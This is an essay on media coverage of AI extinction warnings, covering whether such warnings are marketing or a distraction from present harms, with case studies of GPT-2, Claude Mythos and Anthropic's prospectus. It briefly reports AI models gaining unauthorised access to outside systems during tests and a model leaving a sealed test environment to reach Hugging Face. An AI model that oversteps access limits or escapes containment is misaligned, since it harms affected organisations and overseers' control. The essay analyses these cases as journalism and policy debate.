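The largest such survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent for most wordings and 10 percent for one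 that mentioned people's inability to control AI. Many of the optimists were therefore also worried, and news stories that frame the debate as a quarrel leave this out.

The survey also shows how unreliable the researchers' forecasts are. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but even odds that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that a 69-year gap is hard to defend. About 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The results are good evidence that serious worry is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that the chance of extinction is 5 percent.

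### False balance in both directions

False balance means giving two views equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one. The standard example is news coverage of climate change. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles published in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the views that people contribute to global warming and that natural fluctuations explain it, although by then most climate scientists accepted a human contribution.

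Printing the number of experts on each side may not solve this problem. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler reported an experiment in which people saw how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some also read a comment from each side, and they were worse at telling the claims with wide agreement from the disputed ones. One articulate dissenter can apparently influence readers strongly even when they can see that few experts share the dissenter's view.

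Warnings about AI are harder to sort, because which side is the minority depends on the exact claim. The researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed were fairly evenly split on whether extinction deserves at least a 10 percent chance, so a reporter could fairly quote one from each side. Few of them seem to think disaster nearly certain, but their median estimate of 5 percent is also a long way from "preposterously ridiculous". A programme that gives Yudkowsky and LeCun equal time leaves out the view closest to the middle, that the risk is fairly small but still far too large to ignore.

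The opposite error is to report a common worry as one person's oddity. The Saturday Evening Post came close to this in 1950, when it portrayed Wiener as an eccentric and the men who built computers as sensible. A month earlier, Time had found that nearly all of those men were worried about the consequences. A profile of a "prophet of doom" can have the same effect now. The label may suit Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but a reader who meets the idea of losing control of AI only in coverage of him could easily conclude that it is his idea alone, and that rejecting him is enough reason to reject it.

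## The argument that warnings are advertising

The business daily in the invented example dismissed an engineer's warning under the headline "AI firm talks up its product again". Critics have turned that suspicion into a general argument about the AI industry:

1. AI companies gain when their products seem immensely powerful.
2. Warnings of extinction make the products seem that powerful.
3. Journalists repeat the warnings without asking who benefits.
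4. The public should therefore discount the warnings.

The argument became prominent again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

### Criti-hype and its descendants

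The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 (Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). He was criticising people, mainly academics and journalists, who accept a company's boasts but present as harmful what the company presents as good. If a social network tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, for example, a critic who accuses it of mind control is endorsing that claim.

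The term "criti-hype" has since come to refer to technology companies' criticism of themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". One can answer Vinsel's charge by testing whether the technology works as claimed, but answering Jones's also requires evidence of what the speakers intend.

Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock market listings need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that customers will assume a technology able to wipe out civilisation can handle their email.

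The science writer Philip Ball puts more of the blame on the industry's control of the debate. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), he says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. Reporters then assume that the people who make AI know best. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". A reporter who treats a job at an AI company as the qualification for judging AI's future will seldom call a linguist or a historian.

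Ball thinks the industry now seems to believe its own myth. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) also grant that the belief is sincere, writing in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. They see pessimists and enthusiasts as "two sides of the same coin", because both expect AI to become autonomous and powerful. Proof that Coxon was sincere would therefore not change most of these critics' minds.

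Ball's history is harder to defend. His article includes the claim that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, but his examples of earlier warnings come from Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of them ran an AI company, so although the companies may have made the story more prominent, they didn't start it.

### What a warning sells

AI companies benefit from seeming powerful, and they can also benefit from a reputation for worrying about that power. According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so the company's warnings may have helped recruit him.

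Whether a warning makes a product attractive depends on the danger it describes. If a company says that its model is so good at breaking into computers that criminals would want it, a bank's security team learns that the model has a skill the bank needs. If the company says that the model may ignore instructions or resist being switched off, it is describing a defect that would put buyers off. Serazio's line about email treats power and usefulness as the same thing, but an office wants a program that is obedient as well as clever. The second premise is therefore more convincing for warnings about misuse than for warnings about loss of control, which usually present extinction as the possible outcome.

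Serazio's own research also complicates the argument that warnings are advertising. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. In the commercials he describes, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. He thinks companies need cosy scenes like these because AI is deeply unpopular. If so, talk of extinction probably makes the advertisers' job harder. IBM's campaign to present computers as obedient tools rested on a similar view.

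Investors may react differently from customers, since they can profit from a small chance of an enormous success. A survey experiment could measure both reactions by having people read either the company's warning or a plain description, then asking what they would pay for the product or for the company's shares.

Bode (2026) says in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the industry "convinced the press to hyperventilate", and Jones complains that journalists repeat round numbers and seldom ask for evidence. Some coverage fits these complaints. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", for example, the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." But neither critic counts how often this happens. Serazio made his case in Fortune, a business magazine, and journalists raised the question of publicity within days of the announcements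 in 2019 and the spring of 2026. The third premise is true of some interviews and many headlines, but not of the press in general.

### Investors, regulators and the Pentagon

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes the most direct claim about money in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it declared in April 2026 that a model was too dangerous to release. Sales could also explain the jump. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), investors valued the company at $965 billion when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about 20 times revenue. The timing doesn't show how much of the jump came from the warning, the revenue, or what buyers thought of the model itself.

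Anthropic had to address investors more formally in its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026. Semafor's business desk had already wondered, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), how the lawyers would word the possibility of ending civilisation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the blunt statement that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. It also reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

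The State of AI argues that the warning in the prospectus differs from earlier warnings, which carried little risk for the company, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. That is a good reason to take the prospectus more seriously than a blog post, but it doesn't prove that the company believes the warning. Lawyers like to list every conceivable danger because an investor who loses money has a weaker case if the company described the risk beforehand.

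Public fear also hurts AI companies. Before the prospectus came out, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic would name public hostility to AI companies as a key risk to its business. Warnings can also bring demands for regulation. *The Nation* summed up the message of Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, as "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively", a message a marketing department would be unlikely to choose.

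Some critics reply that large companies want regulation because they can afford rules that would ruin a small one. Andrew Ng said in 2023 that big technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. The companies' lobbying gives this theory mixed support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. But the next year OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A company that expected to profit from any regulation would have welcomed the bill. Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support.

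Anthropic's dispute with the US military is a clearer case of a company losing business, but Anthropic lost it by restricting its product, which costs more than describing a danger does. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

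### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the program on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and the program could continue a news story for several plausible paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would withhold the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it might be wrong and that other researchers could build the same thing.

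OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement warned about misuse. It didn't mention extinction or loss of control, and it didn't contain the words "too dangerous". Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". The Guardian's was "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse", which turned a worry about spam into the rebellion frame. Wired's version was still in use seven years later, when The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that OpenAI had declared the model "too dangerous to release", with the phrase in quotation marks.

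OpenAI helped create the excitement. According to The Next Web, it emailed selected journalists in advance and asked them to hold their stories until a set time, so the articles appeared together. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. The email also mixed news of GPT-2 with a general discussion of when laboratories should publish their work. OpenAI later said it hadn't known GPT-2 to be dangerous but hadn't been sure it was safe. The Next Web thought most of the reporting was quite deep and blamed the headlines.

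Many researchers suspected that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to attract the media. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no other reason to withhold it. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in a post that Zeus News reproduces, thought both sides had a point. OpenAI's staff often talked about misuse, so the model's fake articles might really have alarmed them. But the laboratory also had a habit of publicising immature work, and he expected that any of dozens of groups could produce something similar within a month or two. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved of the decision to withhold the model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

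OpenAI then released the model in stages, publishing versions 8 percent of the full size in February, 23 percent in May and 50 percent in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and two other organisations had adopted staged release for their own models. The full version followed in November. In tests at Cornell University, people gave its writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the half-size model. Other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the program to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

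The advertising argument explains the embargo and the attention better than it explains the nine months that followed. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it needed money. It set up a profit-making arm in March and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, and fame may have helped with both. But an organisation that only wanted headlines had little reason to spend months on studies with four universities and research centres and then give the model away. The warning was reasonable about cheap machine-written text in general, but it exaggerated the importance of this one program. Staged release can't explain much of the lack of misuse, because several other groups already had copies.

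### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make the model generally available because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems first.

This time the company published evidence. The Decoder describes a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for the previous model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, but cautioned that the systems the model attacked had almost no defences.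 In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared attacking them to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

Much of the coverage discussed both the danger and the publicity. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that many of his colleagues had expected a model like this. He still advised everyone defending a network to take it seriously. The developer Simon Willison called such announcements "a great way to build buzz around a new model", but thought the caution was justified in this case. Swire noted that security firms and companies' own security chiefs have an incentive to stress the worst outcome too, so the outside experts reporters consult may share the bias.

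Two months later, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Marcus called this a routine of "scare, hype, release", and pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had signed the GPT-2 announcement before helping to found Anthropic. His summary leaves out the restrictions on Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it was identical to the restricted Mythos 5 except that it limited what users could ask and didn't answer questions about security, biology or chemistry. Anthropic had also said in April that it intended to release such models once it had suitable safeguards. Marcus is right that the company gained both the publicity and the sales, but the ability it had warned about stayed restricted, as one would expect if it meant the warning.

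### Who is speaking

The advertising argument is about companies, but its users often apply it to everyone who gives a similar warning.

| Who warns | What they may gain | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Investment, recruits, influence over new rules | Customers' trust, freedom from regulation |
| Academics | Attention, research grants | Colleagues' respect |
| Campaigners | Donations, book sales | Credibility if nothing happens |
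| Staff who resign | Fame, a career in campaigning | Salary, shares, later jobs in the industry |

Academics and campaigners have interests too, but they don't gain from selling AI. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt that would ruin the companies their book is said to advertise.

Staff who resign can lose a great deal. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon's sacrifice is harder to judge. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, notes that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Employees usually have to stay longer than that to own their shares, so he may have given up future pay rather than wealth he already had.

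Those who warn also reply that their views are older than the companies. Norbert Wiener published his argument about machines that follow their goals literally in 1960, and Yudkowsky was writing about the danger in the early 2000s. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing AI accidents. The names Marcus found on the GPT-2 announcement could therefore be evidence of a sales technique or of a lasting belief.

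The dates show that these people did not invent the fear to sell a product. But a belief that began sincerely can persist because it is profitable. Someone who thinks AI will be overwhelmingly powerful is also more likely to start an AI company, so the industry's leaders were never a random sample of opinion about AI.

### How large should the discount be?

A speaker's motive affects how much weight a warning deserves as testimony, but not whether it is true. Sunlight causes skin cancer even though sunscreen manufacturers profit from fear of the disease.

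Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. An independent expert would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if the system were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it were not. The expert's alarm is four times as likely if the system is dangerous, so hearing it raises the reader's odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. A company that likes publicity might give the warning 90 percent of the time if the system were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Its warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the system is dangerous, so the reader's estimate rises to about 14 percent.

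If a company would give the warning whether or not its system was dangerous, the warning carries no information, and the estimate stays at 10 percent. It would fall only if companies were more likely to warn about safe systems than about dangerous ones, which would be strange. So a reader who dismisses the warning entirely still has no reason to feel safer than before. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance from a company with something to sell.

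### What a reader can check

Readers can usually start to assess a warning from the article about it. The most useful thing to look for is a claim that outsiders can test. In 2019 OpenAI asked people to trust its judgement about a model they couldn't examine. In 2026 a government institute tested Mythos Preview and reported both its success rate and the weakness of the defences. Readers can't examine a percentage chance of extinction in the same way if it comes with no reasoning.

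A reader can also see what the speaker gave up and whether they later reversed that decision. Delaying a product, turning down a contract or leaving a job requires a greater sacrifice than giving an interview. If a company later releases a model it had restricted, it should explain in its announcement what changed, and customers can find out whether the dangerous function is still blocked.

A company's messages to different audiences ought to agree. One can check this by comparing its chief executive's interviews with its prospectus, television commercials and letters to legislators. A company deserves suspicion if it warns of extinction on a podcast but opposes every binding safety rule, or if it supports only rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

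It also helps to check when the speaker first expressed the view, and whether anyone without a stake in the company reached it independently. Such people are not hard to find. Katja Grace's survey, for example, covered thousands of published AI researchers, many of whom had no AI company to promote.

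## The argument that warnings distract from present harm

The distraction argument is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as fraud, faked sexual images, biased hiring software and pollution from data centres. This criticism can apply even to researchers with no AI company to promote, because a sincere warning can take up as much of a legislature's time as a cynical one.

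The argument combines three claims:

- Warnings make individuals less concerned about present harm.
- Warnings take up news space that would otherwise go to present harm.
- Warnings lead lawmakers and funders to spend their time and money elsewhere.

Warnings could reduce public concern about present harms, news coverage of them, or action on them by lawmakers and funders, and any of these effects could occur without the others. Voters might stay worried about biased software, for example, while their senator spends the year on machines escaping human control. An experiment can test how a warning affects readers' concern, but only counts of coverage can show how news space changes, and only laws, budgets and grants can show what lawmakers and funders did.

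All three claims depend on what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a legislature spends 10 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harm. After a wave of warnings it spends 30 hours, half of them on extinction, so present harm gets 15. If the legislature would otherwise have stayed at 10 hours, the warnings added 5 hours for present harm. But if a popular new chatbot would have raised the total to 20 hours anyway, all on present harm, the warnings reduced the time spent on present harm by 5 hours.

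Calling warnings a distraction also assumes that the neglected problem matters more. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone will think that risk deserves attention, even if present harm gets less as a result. So the argument can't show that a warning is mistaken without a separate reason to think the risk is small.

### The case for the argument

Several AI ethics researchers made this argument in June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023) collects their remarks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said people were using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji said the story distracted from areas where people could start work immediately. A *Nature*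 editorial said talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and hindered regulation. In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, objected to calling hypothetical harms more important than existing ones because doing so "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Most people who argued that warnings distract from present harm didn't explain how this happens. In the magazine Noema, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a few prominent voices can move everyone's attention at once.

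Whittaker also had a moral objection. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces an interview in which she said AI systems already threatened low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argued that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the others don't matter until then. This objection applies most clearly to people who put extinction first and tell the victims of present harm to wait. It has less force against someone who warns of extinction and also wants a law against biased software.

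The argument returned in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. Natasha Lennard replied in The Intercept with *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). She refuses to speculate about whether the executives believe what they say, but argues that either way, existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of their products. She finds the timing suspicious, because people of different political views were starting to unite against data centres and AI in classrooms.

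Lennard's strongest point is that warnings about machine intelligence can be convenient for executives without any plot. An executive who is asked about a data centre's water supply can talk about the fate of humanity instead, and may do so sincerely. The timing of the executives' warnings is weaker evidence, because they spoke within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which is a simpler explanation. Opposition to data centres had also been growing for so long that almost any date in 2026 would have looked suspicious.

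Philip Ball adds that these stories can misdirect blame. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model meant to stay in a sealed test environment reached the data platform Hugging Face. Many reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In Entman's terms, the rogue-machine story presents the cause as a wilful machine rather than a careless company. Readers who accept it may not ask for better security, even if they stay just as worried about present harm.

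The episode, however, was both a present harm and a small loss of control, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Ball says the operators could have switched the model off at any time "had they been paying attention", but the same was true of the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about individuals in three online experiments. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in PNAS in April 2025 (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers found all 10,800 participants through Prolific, a website that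 recruits people for surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with its opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The second read five about AI's immediate dangers, the third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

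Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

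| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold by chance.

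The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February they also made people more inclined to believe that it could cause immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. The only result that supports the argument is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. One possible reason for the fall is that a biased hiring program may seem trivial to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

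The fall did not reappear in June. The June figures imply that the true effect on the impact rating was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a large fall is unlikely among Americans. But half of the people in the May experiment were British, and the June experiment had no British participants, so we can't tell from it whether they had reacted differently.

In the June experiment, people in all the groups rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harm includes human extinction. Perhaps many ratings clustered near 10, the top of the scale, or perhaps people found extinction too unreal to rate separately.

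These ratings measure belief, not worry, although the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. Worry about present harm would be unlikely to collapse while belief in it held steady, so the experiments are still good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people care less about present harm.

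*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the result further, citing it as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". But Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines and answered straight away, while the public has heard such warnings for years. The extinction headlines also didn't replace anything else participants would have read in the survey, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats the finding as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, and says it leaves questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulation open.

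### Months of repetition and limited news space

Nobody seems to have tracked the same people's concern about AI's present harm through months of warnings about AI. The nearest parallel is the COVID-19 pandemic, which let researchers test whether a huge new danger would reduce concern about climate change. Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that one concern displaces another, and earlier research had suggested that the 2008 recession reduced concern about climate change in this way.

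Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious they considered it for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Over the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

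Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. If AI is similar, warnings of extinction could reduce news coverage of present harm without making people less worried about it.

The parallel is limited because no warning about AI has dominated the news as the pandemic did. The pandemic and climate change are also separate subjects, while extinction and biased hiring software both count as AI stories. An editor who runs a piece on extinction may therefore decide that readers want more about AI and commission one on hiring.

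Counts of coverage can mislead if they give only shares. A newspaper might run 100 stories on AI risk one year, 60 of them about present harm, and 200 the next year, 90 of them about present harm. The share would fall from 60 to 45 percent, but readers would get 30 more stories about present harm. Across 27 countries from 2022 to 2024, existential risk ranked only fifth of six types of risk in the news (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*). A subject that small seems unlikely to have displaced most coverage of present harm, though it could still have dominated front pages for a few weeks.

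Grunewald looked for displacement in what people search for on Google, not in what newspapers print. After the warnings of spring 2023, searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were more common than before. General interest in AI was also rising, so Grunewald used a statistical model to try to separate its effect from that of the warnings. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other estimates were close to zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is wrong. The estimates are therefore weak evidence, but they don't show a general collapse of interest in present harm.

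### What lawmakers and funders did

The claim about lawmakers has the most serious evidence. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares official documents from before and after the warnings of 2023. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules companies had agreed to in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

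This shows that the warnings reached the Commission's leaders, but not that the Commission dropped any other concerns. The EU's 2024 AI Act still banned uses such as social scoring and regulated AI in hiring and credit. Companies had many other reasons to want weaker rules, including the cost of complying with them.

Geoff Mulgan argues in *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) that companies support work on the safety of AI models as an alternative to legislation, and that this work absorbs bright people who might have written enforceable rules. His main example is Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which launched an institute to test models. Even Grunewald counts the summit as some evidence of crowding out, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned dangers related to extinction. But the organisers had said that existing international talks and national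 governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Mulgan also lists university ethics centres among the distractions, so he objects to any work that doesn't lead to law.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as advanced models. Buolamwini, who had warned that month about the loss of legislative attention, called it "quite comprehensive".

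American states enacted 144 laws on AI in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the policy tracker MultiState. Deepfakes were the subject of 67 of them. Two, in California and New York, required the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted another 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, mostly by requiring warnings that the chatbot isn't human and protections for children and people at risk of self-harm. At least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was close to adopting a new safety law for the most advanced models.

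After three years of prominent warnings, state legislators were writing laws mostly about present harm, including harm from the data centres that Lennard says the warnings help people ignore. The number of laws is a crude measure, since a one-page ban on fake images counts as much as a long law governing a whole industry. The counts also don't show how many laws there would have been without the warnings.

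Broad protection against one present harm, algorithmic discrimination, did collapse almost completely in 2026, according to Brennen. Many of the critics of 2023 had worked on this subject. Colorado, which had passed the leading law in 2024, cut it back severely. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, and had told officials to leave laws on child safety and data centres alone. Brennen thinks this may have steered states towards those subjects. Warnings of extinction are not the obvious cause of the collapse, since the administration also opposed state laws on the most advanced models, and people worried about extinction were losing to it too.

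Federal documents give Lennard more support. MIT researchers used a language model to sort about 1,000 governance documents, most of them US federal documents, by the risks they covered. Security, privacy and transparency were among the best covered, while environmental harm and the concentration of power were among the least. The model tended to overstate coverage where there was little, and the documents mostly covered risks other than extinction. But the documents in this collection do neglect environmental harm.

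Grants are easier to track than attention. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Grunewald takes figures like these as a sign that money was not moving away from such work, but acknowledges that foundations decide slowly. Foundations that already specialise in social justice would also be among the last to move their money elsewhere. A shift would be more likely to appear in government research budgets or among donors new to AI.

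*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) claims that research funders favour futuristic projects over work on bias. But the paper is about the debate over robot rights, and it relies on work from 2022, so the extinction warnings of 2023 can't have caused the preference it describes.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply to the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They examine four effects that critics attribute to warnings of extinction: more investment in AI, more power for technology executives, corporate control of the debate, and laws aimed at the future. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, for example, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings.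 They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but grant that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing bias from a model's training data may do nothing to keep the model under control.

Their questions are the right ones, but their answers rely heavily on Grunewald, so the two replies are not independent. The writers also have a stake in the answer, as the critics do. Grunewald works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people worried about extinction, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter asking for a pause.

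### The reverse charge

People who fear extinction sometimes make the opposite complaint, that talk of present harm crowds out preparation for larger risks. In reply to Nature's editorial, *Big bang, low bar* argues that dismissing a very large risk because it seems unlikely is bad risk management. The complaint has some basis in practice. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee also said that it couldn't rule out catastrophe.

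The hostility comes from both sides. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records that some people on the other side had dismissed concern about present harm as "pet issues". Such insults show that the two groups of researchers are rivals, but not necessarily that either group draws attention away from the other's concerns.

There is even less evidence for the reverse charge, that news about present harm distracts individuals from the warnings, than for the original one. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate risks, but they tested a hypothesis about the effect of the extinction headlines. The pandemic studies suggest that one worry seldom displaces another, and this should hold whichever danger comes first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, even recommend emphasizing everyday harm as a better way to win public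 support for governing AI.

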